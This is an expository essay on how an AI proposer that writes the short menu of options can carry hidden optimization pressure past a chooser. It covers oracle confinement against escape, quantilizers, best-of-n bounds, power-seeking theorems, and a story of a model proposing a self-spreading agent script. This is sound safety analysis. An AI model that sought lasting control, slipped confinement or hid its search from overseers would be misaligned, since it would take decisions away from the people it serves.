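# Optimization pressure in AI systems that write the options others choose from

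## Who chooses and who writes the options

A highly capable AI system could be useful well before anyone would trust it to act on its own. One proposal in AI safety is to use such a system only for forecasting. People give it a few options, it predicts the outcome of each, and they choose the one with the best predicted outcome. Because the system evaluates only those few options, it can't search all possible actions for the one with the highest score, so the extreme actions that such a search might find are never considered.

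Much depends on who writes the short list of options. A committee of engineers might write it, or another AI model might. That model may have generated thousands of drafts and kept only the highest-scoring ones. In that case, the search that the short list was meant to prevent already happened while the list was being written.

The *proposer* is the person or model that writes the candidate options, and the *menu* is the short list of those options. The *chooser* makes the final choice, and may be a person or a fixed rule that a program applies to the forecasts. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly a process favours options that score well on some measure, compared with a baseline that ignores the measure. Taking the highest-scoring of eight plans exerts some pressure, while drawing one at random exerts none. A proposer that picked those eight from a million drafts may have exerted far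 more before the chooser saw the menu.

### A predictor and a rule

A *conditional predictor* is a system that forecasts what would happen if someone took a given action. An ordinary forecast, such as one of next spring's rainfall, is a single estimate. But whether a city's taps will run for the next five years depends on what its water authority does, so the predictor has to make a separate forecast for each action the authority might take.

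Economists and computer scientists have studied a human version of this arrangement, the decision market. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, describe it as a set of prediction markets, one for each action, together with a decision rule that turns the resulting forecasts into a choice. Under the MAX rule, the decision maker always selects the action with the highest predicted probability of the desired outcome. In the notation common in AI research this is an *argmax rule*:

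$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in M} P(\text{success} \mid a)$$

Here $M$ is the menu. The rule evaluates every action $a$ in $M$ and returns the one whose forecast is best, so it cannot return anything outside $M$.

Suppose the water authority is considering eight plans, including a new reservoir, a leak repair programme, a desalination plant and a contract to buy water from a neighbouring utility. It asks a predictor which plan is most likely to secure supply for five years, and it will adopt the top-ranked plan.

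Another possible plan for this authority would install management software that reads the meters, spots shortages early and buys water from the neighbours before prices rise. The plan would work very well, but terms deep inside it also give the software lasting control of metering and emergency purchasing, which no official could easily take back. This is a *power-seeking plan*, meaning one that gains or keeps resources, access or control beyond what the people who set the task had in mind. The definition concerns the plan's content, so it applies even if the software has no aims and the plan's author means no harm. Whether the metering plan is among the eight depends on who wrote them.

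The MAX rule has its own known weakness, which is that forecasters can profit from false forecasts. Only the chosen action produces a result, so nobody can check the forecasts for the others. Suppose the market forecast is 80% for leak repair, which is correct, and 30% for the reservoir, which one trader knows should be 70%. If she corrects only the reservoir forecast, the authority still repairs the leaks and she earns nothing. If she also lowers the leak repair forecast to 60%, the authority builds the reservoir and pays her for improving that forecast. She loses no money on the false leak repair forecast because the authority never repairs the leaks, and the authority ends up with a 70% plan when it could have had an 80% one.

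The standard fix is to choose partly at random. Each action $j$ gets some probability $\phi_j$ above zero, and if the authority takes that action, the market multiplies the score for forecasts about it by $1/\phi_j$. A forecast about an action with a one-in-a-hundred chance of selection thus gets a hundred times the ordinary score if that action is taken. The probability and the multiplier cancel in expectation, and Wang and Pfeiffer show that a forecaster then expects the same payoff as in a separate, honest market on each action. The drawback is that the authority must sometimes take an action it believes to be worse. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, try to avoid this by scoring the forecasts against information the authority already holds, which lets it pick the best action again.

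An AI predictor has no money in a market, but its forecasts for rejected plans go unchecked too. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe an oracle AI as a system that makes forecasts and does not autonomously pursue goals. They point out that publishing a forecast can change the outcome it predicts, as when a predicted share price leads investors to buy. Both problems are serious for anyone building a predictor, but the problem of the menu is separate. It would remain even if the authority had a predictor whose every forecast was honest and accurate.

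### Tool AI and the list of all possible actions

Suppose the authority drops the eight plans and lets $M$ be everything it could conceivably do. The plan with the best forecast might now be metering, or it might be something odder, such as emptying half the city, which would secure the water supply for whoever was left. The predictor has made no mistake in either case. The authority asked only about supply, so a wide enough search will select plans without regard to anything else. If control over other people's decisions helps even slightly against drought, the argmax rule favours plans that take such control.

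Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) argued over this kind of machine by email. Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought a powerful AI could report the likely consequences of actions and leave the acting to people. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer worried about AI risk, replied that such a predictor would be one trivial step from disaster, since anyone could attach a small "master" program with a measurable goal. His example was a program that repeatedly queries the predictor for which packets to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. The master program needs no intelligence, because it only loops over possible messages and keeps the one with the best forecast, which makes it an argmax rule over a very large menu. Karnofsky agreed that the predictor would be enormously dangerous, though he worried more about a person using it to seize power than about a runaway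 program.

Karnofsky then wrote out his idea in a few lines of code. The program turns the user's request into a scoring function and takes a fixed list called "all possible actions" as input. For each action, it predicts the outcome, computes the score, and keeps the action if it scores higher than any before it. It then reports the highest-scoring action to the user. He thought only the prediction function had to exceed what people and computers could already do, and when he asked Tallinn which function worried him, Tallinn named that one.

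The argument became widely known a year later, when Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, criticised the institute, which researched the dangers of AI, for neglecting the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity. An agent executes that action, whereas a tool shows it to a person, with its likely effects and some alternatives, and the person can use or ignore it. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores several routes and shows the best one, but has no goal that would be served by tricking the driver into taking it. He thought intelligence in general probably works in separate steps, considering possible actions and then scoring them. If so, programmers could leave out the instruction to execute the best action and keep everything else.

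Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered the same year, partly by pointing out that Google Maps does not check all possible routes and that no planner for real-world problems could check all possible actions. A planner needs some way to find good candidates without looking at everything. He gave the example of the Rubik's Cube. A computer can check whether any given sequence of moves solves the cube and count the moves exactly, but short solutions were still hard to find. By Yudkowsky's account, it took fifteen years to prove that some positions need at least twenty moves, and another fifteen to produce an algorithm that solves every position in twenty or fewer. So a planner along Karnofsky's lines needs a component that his sketch left out, a proposer that invents the candidates. The proposer may well have to be the cleverest part of the machine, because good candidates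 for a hard problem are rare.

### The short menu as a remedy

If the danger comes from running an argmax over every possible plan, the obvious response is to shorten the list. The metering plan cannot be adopted if it is not among the eight plans in $M$, however favourable its forecast.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) analyze a strict version of this. They assume a worst case in which a question-answering system of unlimited intelligence would get the highest possible reward by escaping its confinement, and at least one possible answer would let it escape. If the system can say anything, it gives that answer. Their "low-bandwidth Oracle" can only choose from a list $L$ of permitted answers, in the extreme case "yes" and "no", and the people in charge have made sure that nothing on $L$ leads to escape. Under those assumptions, the system's intelligence no longer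 matters much, because it cannot give the harmful answer.

Everything then depends on the words "have made sure". Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest, as one method, estimating the length of the shortest harmful message and permitting only shorter ones. This suits a question such as which company's shares will do best next week, because the answer is a name and the stock exchange supplied the names. It is a poor fit for the water authority, which responds to the very short message "Plan five" by carrying out a document of perhaps two hundred pages. Limiting the length of the answer doesn't limit what those pages contain. Armstrong and O'Rourke also discuss choosing which of several research projects to fund, but they suppose that the list already exists. Wang and Pfeiffer's definition of a decision market likewise begins with a decision maker who has a finite set of actions. That is a reasonable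 starting point for a study of forecasting or confinement, but it leaves out whoever wrote the list.

Individually harmless options still need some care when the chooser returns for more. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that answers which are safe one at a time may be dangerous in combination. For example, the authority might adopt one plan in spring that automates metering and another in autumn that lets the same software make emergency purchases. Each looks modest, but together they amount to the metering plan.

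### Plans that a system only writes down

The tool AI argument came up again in September 2021, when Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, also an AI researcher, discussed by text how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. Ngo asked about a system that makes better plans than any human but does not carry them out and "just writes them down for humans to look at". Yudkowsky replied, "By what criterion is it selecting the plans that humans look at?" He added that if a superintelligent system designs a dangerous molecule, it makes no obvious difference whether the system sends the DNA sequence to a laboratory directly or a person retypes it into an email.

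Ngo countered that some impressive cognition doesn't work by selecting for results. The visual cortex recognises objects without choosing them for their consequences, and perhaps a planning system could produce plans in the same way. Yudkowsky thought this was nearly a contradiction, because a plan is a route to an outcome, and a system that reliably writes good plans is selecting routes that lead to high-scoring outcomes, however it works internally. He asked Ngo to imagine a time machine that outputs whatever will in fact lead to the most paperclips. Its outputs would be dangerous even though it has no mind or desires.

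Ngo then proposed a planner that works only on hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky conceded that such a system could be coherently described and would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". But he argued that if somebody gave it a description of the actual world, it would produce the plans that people had feared, without any internal change. A speaker in the later dialogue *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* made the general point that the problem lies in the difficulty of the search itself, though people commonly make the mistake of placing it in the AI that decides.

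When someone chooses from a menu, the chooser's restraint therefore doesn't show that the proposer is safe. An official who picks one of eight plans, or a rule that takes the best of eight forecasts, does very little searching, but any search that went into the options happened before the choice. Yudkowsky's argument applies only to search that is strong enough, though, and strength comes in degrees. The leak-repair engineer also selects plans for their results when she throws out the ones that would obviously fail, and nobody considers her shortlist a threat for that reason. Yudkowsky's question about the criterion is the right one to ask of a proposer, and the answer depends on the kind of proposer.

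### Three sorts of proposer

A person who writes the menu picks options based on experience, habit, law, budget and what colleagues would endorse. She considers perhaps a few dozen ideas. She may have interests of her own, as a contractor who sells metering software does, but she has not tested a million variants against the predictor. Her options therefore stay fairly close to the *baseline distribution*, which is the options that would come up, and how often, if nobody searched for a high score. If engineers write something like the metering plan once in many thousands of proposals, a menu of eight will almost never contain it.

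A model that imitates people should behave much the same way, provided the imitation is good. A language model trained only to predict the text of engineers' reports can write eight plans in a minute, but it should seldom write plans that engineers seldom write. Ngo took some comfort from GPT-3, a text-predicting model of the time, which could do a range of reasoning tasks while showing little sign of pursuing goals. Yudkowsky attributed this to many memorised shallow patterns. He also thought that getting fully general abilities by predicting text about goal-directed reasoning "doesn't actually help", since the model then has to learn that reasoning. This objection is strongest when the authority wants plans better than any engineer could write. If plans of ordinary professional quality, produced quickly, are enough, the model doesn't need to surpass the people it imitates.

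Suppose instead that developers trained the model to score well, by sending millions of draft plans to the predictor and adjusting the model each time to make the higher-scoring drafts more likely. If the metering plan scores higher than the reservoir on the forecast, those adjustments favour it, no matter how rarely an engineer would have thought of it. All eight entries on the menu may then be versions of the metering plan, with slightly different wording in the clause about purchasing, and the argmax rule will return the highest-scoring one. For most of the language models that companies sell today, developers combine imitation with this kind of training. They first train the model to predict text that people wrote, and then reward it for outputs that score well.

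## How much a short menu limits optimization

A menu of eight options protects the water authority well if engineers wrote it, but offers no protection if every option is a version of the metering plan. A short calculation covers both cases and separates the safety due to the menu's length from the safety due to its author.

### The factor of n

Let $D$ be the set of dangerous options, $n$ the number of items on the menu, and $q$ the distribution from which the proposer draws each item, so that $q(D)$ is the chance that any one item is dangerous. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. A menu of $n$ items therefore contains a dangerous one with probability at most $n \cdot q(D)$. The chooser can pick a dangerous option only if the menu contains one, so if $P(D)$ is the chance that the final choice is dangerous,

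$$P(D) \le n \cdot q(D)$$

With one dangerous plan in every 10,000 and a menu of eight, the final choice is dangerous at most eight times in 10,000.

The bound holds whatever the chooser does. It covers a corrupt official who adopts the metering plan whenever he sees it, and an argmax rule that ranks such plans highest. The drafts don't have to be independent. Eight plans from one office may all share the same mistake, and the sum of their chances of being dangerous is still an upper limit on the chance that the menu contains a dangerous plan. (If the drafts are independent, that chance is exactly $1-(1-q(D))^n$, which is very close to $n \cdot q(D)$ when $q(D)$ is small.) The bound also holds if the proposer composes the menu as a whole. In that case $q(D)$ is the chance of a dangerous option averaged over the $n$ places on the menu, and $n \cdot q(D)$ is the expected number of dangerous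 options.

The same argument works for any other set of options. The chooser can make an outcome at most $n$ times as likely as it would be if the authority took one item from the proposer at random. This bound does not limit $q(D)$. If half the proposer's plans are dangerous, eight independent drafts include at least one dangerous plan in 255 cases out of 256. The bound then gives only $P(D) \le 4$, which is true of any probability. An official who recognised the dangerous plans could still choose a safe one, but an argmax rule will choose a dangerous plan if it has the best forecast.

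### Selection before and after the menu

To see how much the proposer has contributed, compare $q$ with the baseline distribution, written $p$. The final choice differs from the baseline by a ratio, and the ratio splits in two:

$$\log\frac{P(D)}{p(D)} = \log\frac{q(D)}{p(D)} + \log\frac{P(D)}{q(D)}$$

This is always true because $q(D)$ cancels. The first term on the right is the proposer's share of the pressure towards $D$, and the second is the chooser's. With a menu of $n$ items, the chooser's term is at most $\log n$. The proposer's term has a maximum of $\log(1/p(D))$, reached when every item on the menu is dangerous.

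Yudkowsky's 2008 blog post *Measuring Optimization Power* proposed measuring optimization in bits. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of one over the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, so each additional bit halves that share. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of someone who gets the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the share is a quarter and the result is 2 bits. A one-in-a-million solution comes to 19.9 bits, as *How to measure optimisation power* notes. Choosing the best of $n$ options amounts to $\log_2 n$ bits of selection, so a menu of eight allows the chooser 3 bits.

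The count is meaningful only relative to a stated baseline. Yudkowsky gives the example of shuffling a book's letters at random. It would take far more than a trillion shuffles to get a play as good as Shakespeare's, so against that baseline even a bad play represents a great deal of optimization. Any readable plan for a water system, even a dull one, would likewise score thousands of bits against random letters. The useful baseline for the authority is what competent engineers write.

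Now some numbers. Say that one baseline draft in a million is dangerous. Eight baseline drafts then include a dangerous one with a probability of about 8 in a million. Next, let a model privately write a million such drafts, rank them by forecast and submit the top eight, and assume that dangerous drafts rank highest. A million drafts contain one dangerous draft on average, but the number varies from batch to batch, and about 37% of batches contain none:

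$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1-\frac{1}{e} \approx 0.63$$

In the other 63%, a dangerous draft ranks highest on the menu, and the authority adopts it under the argmax rule. The authority's risk has risen by a factor of about 79,000, although its menu has not grown and its rule has not changed.

Picking the best of a million drafts takes roughly 20 bits of selection. The model supplied 17 by cutting the million to eight, or one in 125,000, and the chooser supplied the other 3. The split is nearly the same for dangerous drafts. They rise from one in a million drafts to about one in eight places on the average menu, which is 17 bits. The chooser then raises their share from 12.5% of menu places to 63% of adopted drafts, a factor of five, or 2.3 bits. This is less than 3 bits because some batches contain two or three dangerous drafts and the chooser can adopt only one.

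The table shows what happens when only the amount of private searching changes. The menu has eight items in every row.

| Drafts the proposer compares | Chance of a dangerous draft on the menu | Proposer's selection | Chooser's selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0008% | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 7.0 bits | 3 bits |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 13.6 bits | 3 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 16.9 bits | 3 bits |
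| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 20.3 bits | 3 bits |

Someone who inspects only the menu and the rule for choosing from it sees no difference between the rows.

### The average ratio and the largest one

Machine learning researchers usually measure this kind of selection with a different quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average of $\log(P/q)$ over the options that the selecting process actually returns. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart’s law*, a 2022 post about what happens when developers optimize a proxy for what they want, uses it as the measure of "how much optimization we have done". For *best-of-n sampling*, in which a program draws $n$ outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one, the post gives the divergence as

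$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula uses the natural logarithm, so its result is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For eight drafts it gives 1.2 nats, or 1.7 bits, well short of 3 bits.

The gap exists because $\log n$ measures the largest increase in any draft's probability, while the KL divergence measures the average increase among winning drafts, both on a log scale. If each draft has a rank $u$ between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), one random draft is equally likely to have any rank. The best of $n$ has rank $u$ with density $nu^{n-1}$, so drafts at the very top become $n$ times as likely, while middling drafts become less likely. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(nu^{n-1})$ over winning drafts, which equals $\log n$ plus $(n-1)$ times the average of $\log u$. That last average is $-1/n$, so the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is always within one nat of $\log n$.

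*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) bounds the Rényi divergences of best-of-n, a family of measures with an adjustable order $\alpha$. A higher order gives more weight to large probability ratios. At order 1 the bound is the KL formula, and as the order goes to infinity it approaches $\log n$.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula, which researchers had treated as exact for some years, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However many samples the program draws, it can at most return the better output every time, which doubles that output's probability. The true divergence therefore never exceeds $\log 2$, while the formula grows without limit as the number of samples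 increases. They also show that the formula is nearly right when every output is so unlikely that the program almost never draws the same one twice. A two-hundred-page plan easily meets that condition, so the correction hardly matters for the water authority.

Because KL divergence is an average, it can stay small even when a rare, disastrous option becomes much more likely. Consider a proposer that raises dangerous plans from one in a million to one in a hundred and leaves all other plans in their old proportions. Dangerous plans are now 10,000 times as likely, but the proposer's KL divergence from the baseline is only about 0.08 nats, roughly an eighth of a bit, because 99% of its output has hardly changed. A developer who reported only the KL divergence would describe this proposer as almost identical to the baseline. For options that are rare and very bad, the quantity to limit is the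 largest ratio of any option's new probability to its baseline probability. A short menu limits how much the chooser can raise this ratio, but not how much the proposer can.

The proposer's ratio can get large even on the average measure. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model towards outputs that score well. OpenAI reported in 2022 that, in settings such as summarization, it typically reached about 10 nats this way before the results began to get worse by the true standard. Best-of-n sampling would have needed about 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats. The post warns that "not all nats are equal", so this doesn't mean that the trained models behaved like a search over 60,000 drafts. Still, 10 nats is much more than the 1.2 that a chooser adds by taking the best of eight.

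Reading a plan clause by clause is a poor way to detect such a shift. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares an agent trained by reinforcement learning with its base model by measuring how surprising the agent's actions are under the base model. On the Terminal-Bench benchmark, the mean surprise was 12.20 for the trained agent's actions and 10.25 for the base model's own, and the two ranges overlapped substantially. Single steps still looked plausible under the base model. The study measures whole sequences separately by adding up the log-ratios of their steps, and small log-ratios add up quickly. If the proposer is only twice as likely as an engineer to write each clause of a twenty-clause plan, given the clauses before it, the proposer is about a million times as likely to write the whole plan.

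### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor used the same kind of bound to design a safer sort of agent. She was then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky had criticised. Her *quantilizer* starts with a baseline distribution of actions $\gamma$, ranks the actions by expected utility, and picks one at random from the top fraction. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, suggests that $\gamma$ could be a set of actions weighted by how likely a person is to perform them. The agent would then be a compromise between a person and a machine that always takes the action with the highest expected utility.

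Let $c(a)$ be the harm that action $a$ does, including harm that the utility function leaves out, and assume it is never negative. Picking at random from the top 10% makes each action in that group ten times as likely as it was under $\gamma$, and rules out the rest. No action becomes more than ten times as likely, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \sum_a 10\,\gamma(a)\,c(a) = 10\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c]$$

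where $Q(a)$ is the chance that the quantilizer picks $a$. For the top 1% the factor is 100. Nobody has to know which actions are harmful, or how harmful they are, which is the great attraction of the result. A chooser with a menu of $n$ baseline drafts has the same guarantee with a factor of $n$. The bound on $P(D)$ is just the special case in which a dangerous option costs 1 and any other option costs nothing.

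A quantilizer can improve on the baseline more than a short menu does, under the same limit on how much likelier any draft becomes. Beirami and colleagues show that the best of $n$ drafts beats a fresh baseline draft at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, or 89% for a menu of eight. A random pick from the top eighth of the baseline wins about 94% of the time, and it too makes no draft more than eight times as likely. MIRI describes quantilizing as optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way.

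The comparison also shows that ranking many drafts is dangerous only when the program uses the ranking to narrow the field to a handful. Suppose a program ranks a million drafts and picks one at random from the top 125,000. If a single dangerous draft ranks first, the program picks it with a probability of 8 in a million, the same as the risk from a menu of eight baseline drafts.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the idea with a heap of apples, one of them rotten. A random apple from a big heap is very likely sound, but an agent that optimizes its choice as hard as it can may end up choosing only among bad ones. However, the paper also asks, "Where do 'trusted' distributions come from?" It raises the further concern that an operator can keep shrinking the top fraction and get results that seem better and better until something fails, possibly without warning. The table above shows the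 same problem. An authority whose proposer compares 1,000 drafts will probably never see a dangerous plan, but that clean record is weak evidence of what would happen with a million drafts.

Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee. For unrelated decisions the risks add up, so an authority that chose from eight baseline drafts every working day for ten years would run a total risk of about 2%. The risk can grow much faster when each menu builds on the last choice, as with the two modest plans from spring and autumn that together made up the metering plan. Each menu of eight can multiply the chance of a particular sequence by eight, so seven menus in a row can multiply it by about two million, which is 21 bits of optimization from the chooser alone. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions in $\gamma$ tend to have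 very high or very low expected utility.

### When most baseline plans are useless

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, adds the caveat that a baseline may be safe only because most of the plans it produces do nothing. People who want results will reject these and keep sampling until they get a plan that does something interesting. The baseline therefore has to be safe even when restricted to plans that do something interesting.

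Suppose that only ten of the million baseline drafts would secure the water supply for five years, and that the one dangerous draft, the metering plan, is among them. The other 999,990 recommend a public awareness campaign or further study. The authority reads eight drafts, finds none it can use, and keeps asking for eight more until it has eight plans that would work. Each of these has a one-in-ten chance of being dangerous, so the menu has a 57% chance of including at least one dangerous plan.

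It took about 800,000 drafts to fill that menu. The $n$ in the bound has to count every draft considered, including the discarded ones, so the limit is 800,000 times one in a million, or 80%, which is consistent with the 57%. No official would read that many drafts, but a program that filters out the dull ones could do it within hours, and its programmer might not think of the filter as a search. If 10,000 of the million drafts worked instead, only one working plan in 10,000 would be dangerous, and a menu of eight would contain it less than 0.1% of the time.

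*How to safely use an optimizer* describes a way to get good-enough outputs from a powerful system that its users don't trust. Similarly, this method is meant only for goals that most good-enough outputs achieve without dangerous steps, such as releasing the system from confinement. A reply in the post's comments calls this a common limitation of methods that avoid optimizing too hard.

### Does the pressure only move?

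A short menu can lower the total optimization pressure or only move it from the chooser to the proposer. Suppose an authority wants the best plan in a million, but its chooser can compare only eight options. If it uses a proposer that searches a million drafts, the total is still 20 bits. If it gives up that search and takes the best of eight baseline drafts, the total falls from 20 bits to 3. The best of eight is usually a worse plan than the best of a million, so someone may be tempted to put the search back.

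The proposer's term can also be negative. If the proposer screens its drafts and throws out 999 of every 1,000 dangerous ones, it contributes about minus 10 bits. Even if the chooser uses all 3 of its bits to favor dangerous options, the final choice is still about 125 times less likely to be dangerous than a single unscreened draft.

Designers have practical reasons for putting most of the selection in the proposer. Fang, Weng and Ban (2026), in *ASAP*, built a two-stage system for problems such as packing boxes into a container as they arrive. One trained model proposes a few placements for the next box, and a second model picks from them. In a preliminary experiment, the best placement found by a lengthy search was among the proposer's top three more than 65% of the time, even when the boxes differed from those in training. Limiting the search to the proposed placements reduced performance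 only slightly. Choosing among three options supplies at most 1.6 bits of selection, so the proposer did nearly all the narrowing. The proposer's mistakes are also the hardest to repair, because even a perfect selector can't choose a placement that the proposer left out. The same engineering reasons would apply to a system with higher stakes, such as one that writes plans for a water authority.

A proposer can search hard without adding danger, depending on what it searches for. A model that compares a million drafts and submits the eight most clearly written applies 17 bits of selection for clear writing. But if the metering plan is no better written than the others, it reaches the menu with a probability of 8 in a million, the same as if the model had picked eight drafts at random. The 63% in the earlier example came from assuming that dangerous drafts get the best forecasts.

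## Whether plans that work tend to seek power

A proposer that compares a million drafts endangers the water authority only if dangerous drafts tend to get good forecasts. Many writers on AI risk expect they do, but they have two different claims in mind.

In the usual definition, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 2012, *instrumental convergence* is a claim about goals. Some things, such as resources and staying in operation, raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) repeats an example from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, in which an AI turns the whole Earth into computers to get the best chance of proving a mathematical conjecture. The AI has no ill will toward anyone, but any resources that people keep for themselves lower its chance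 of finding the proof.

Turner has since separated instrumental convergence from a claim about plans, which he calls *success-conditioned convergence*. It holds that most plans that would achieve a given hard goal are dangerous, whoever wrote them. A model that only predicts text may have no goals, in which case instrumental convergence doesn't apply to it. The model could still write the metering plan, and the plan could still work because it takes control of purchasing.

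### What filtering for success does

In 2023, Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI risk, made a strong version of the claim that plans that work tend to seek power. He imagined drawing a plan at random from all the plans that could be written down, with shorter plans more likely, and keeping it only if it would achieve something like a fast computer emulation of a human brain. He expected carrying out such a plan would very probably kill everyone, and he attributed the danger to the task rather than the AI.

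Turner's objection is that nobody can say what most successful plans are like without saying how they draw the plans. Weighting by length is one way, and asking engineers is another. The notation of the previous section makes this precise. If $S$ is the set of plans that would succeed, the dangerous share of a proposer's successful plans is

$$q(D \mid S) = q(D) \cdot \frac{q(S \mid D)}{q(S)}$$

The fraction compares how often the proposer's dangerous plans work with how often its plans work in general. If dangerous plans work as often as others, the fraction is 1 and filtering for success adds no danger. The fraction can't exceed $1/q(S)$, so filtering can increase the danger more when the task is harder. In the earlier example, ten drafts in a million worked and the metering plan was one of them, which makes the fraction 100,000. With 10,000 working drafts, it would be 100. The other quantities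 also depend on the proposer. An engineer's clumsy attempt to seize control of metering would probably fail, but a more capable author's attempt might work.

In Turner's account, the world determines the *alignment tax*, which is how much chance of success an AI gives up by keeping to safe plans. If no safe plan can work, the danger lies in attempting the task at all. If safe plans are easy to find, any danger comes from how the AI selects plans. Between those extremes, the AI's way of selecting plans determines whether it accepts the lower chance of success that comes with safe ones. Turner allows a weaker conjecture, that optimizing hard for success will by default produce systems that select dangerous plans, largely because so many successful plans are unsafe.

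A commenter replied with an analogy to two equal containers of gas joined by an open sliding door. Someone who closes the door will almost never trap more than 55% of the particles on one side, because so few arrangements are that uneven. A device that tracked every particle and moved the door at the right moments could trap that many, but the count of arrangements still explains why an ordinary person fails. Counting plans might explain AI failures in the same way, though the commenter took no firm position on whether it does.

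For the water authority, whether plans that work tend to seek power depends on how far the proposer has moved from the baseline distribution. Engineers have already rejected most plans outside that distribution, but a search that ranks drafts only by forecast isn't constrained to stay near it.

### A dangerous answer from a model without aims

In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, Veedrac, a writer on the forum LessWrong, tells a story about a proposer of this sort, a language model with excellent intuition but no wants or memory. One pass through its network amounts to perhaps ten seconds of human thought.

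The owner asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model names two online shops. The owner asks for a better way, and the model outputs a script a few lines long. The script would prompt a language model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each idea, and run all the code.

Veedrac explains this answer without attributing a hidden motive to the model. Language models can turn simple ideas into programs, a helpful assistant would know that, and the script is a plausible way to get more paperclips. The model has no information about how its owner runs it, so the script's command for calling the model is a guess.

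The owner reads the script and decides not to run it. Otherwise, it might have crashed or placed many orders. In the worst case, one of the runs outputs code that keeps track of the time and passes information to later runs. Later runs build on that code, the programs spread to the owner's other computers, and one well-organised branch shuts down the rest. The model is no more capable than before, but the system that has grown around it selects for paperclips.

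Forbidding the particular answer achieves little. If the owner rules out scripts that call this model, the next answer is a script that calls a different one. If the owner asks only for advice on a paperclip factory, the model's answers help to invent self-replicating nanotechnology, which a short string of instructions could turn against everyone. Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from being very good at general tasks, because that makes dangerous things achievable, and that an agent is just one of the most effective tools available.

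The water authority could have a similar exchange. Its model first suggests buying water from the neighbouring utility. When an official asks for something better, the model describes software that reads the meters every hour, prompts a language model for what to do and carries out the response. The model has then proposed most of the metering plan, although nobody involved wanted power.

The story shows that this can happen, but not how often. Veedrac's model learned to predict mostly ordinary text, and Veedrac calls it a coincidence that building an agent is such a good answer. A faithful imitator should therefore suggest building one about as often as people do, which is no longer very rare. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes existing systems in which a user supplies an objective, a language model plans how to achieve it, and software carries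 out the plan and reports back. An engineer might now recommend such a system in good faith. The owner's refusal to run the script also matters, because an argmax rule with a favourable forecast would have accepted it.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner and several co-authors have proved versions of instrumental convergence by counting goals. Suppose the water authority can sign a long contract today, which leads to outcome A, or wait a year and then choose between B and C. There are six ways to assign three different values to A, B and C. B or C has the highest value in four of them, and in those cases an agent that wants the best outcome waits. Waiting is better for most goals because it keeps more outcomes available.

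The general theorems, from 2021, concern an agent that moves among a finite set of states and collects a reward $R(s)$ in each state $s$. Rewards one step further off count for less by a factor $\gamma$. The power of a state is

$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the largest total reward the agent could collect starting from $s$ if its reward function were $R$. The expectation averages over possible reward functions, and the factor in front keeps the result finite when $\gamma$ is close to 1. A state therefore has high power if it is a good place to start for many goals.

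*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) explains the main results clearly. If the futures available from one state include a relabelled copy of those available from another, the first state has at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards among states. Under some further conditions, moving towards the larger set of futures also tends to be optimal. Being switched off is a single state that leads nowhere else, so avoiding it is optimal under most reward functions.

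The counting argument doesn't require the agent to choose optimally. Turner's later work with Prasad Tadepalli extends it to *retargetable* procedures, whose choices shift when someone changes the goal. One example is an official who picks at random among all plans with a forecast above some threshold. The argument applies if swapping the scores of two outcomes also swaps their chances of selection, so it covers even a rule that picks the plan with the worst score. If the larger set contains $n$ separate copies of the smaller one, the shuffled goals that favour the larger set outnumber those that favour the smaller by at least $n$ to 1. An argmax rule, which picks the plan with the highest score, is about as easy to retarget as a procedure can be. Turner concluded that decisions based on expected utility are a problem less because they maximise too hard than because they are so easy to point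 at a bad target.

If waiting offers no copy of what signing offers, most goals can favour signing even when waiting offers more options. Suppose the authority can sign for A or wait, and waiting offers only two gambles, one with a 70% chance of B and a 30% chance of C, and the other with those chances reversed. Six goals value the three outcomes at 1, 0.9 and 0 in some order. Signing is best under the four that value A at 1 or 0.9, because the better gamble is then worth at most 0.7.

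A bigger limitation is that the proofs give every shuffled version of a goal equal weight, but developers don't choose goals by shuffling. The water authority has a single target, a secure supply for five years, and that target may not favour plans that keep options open, even though most targets do.

### What the theorems leave open

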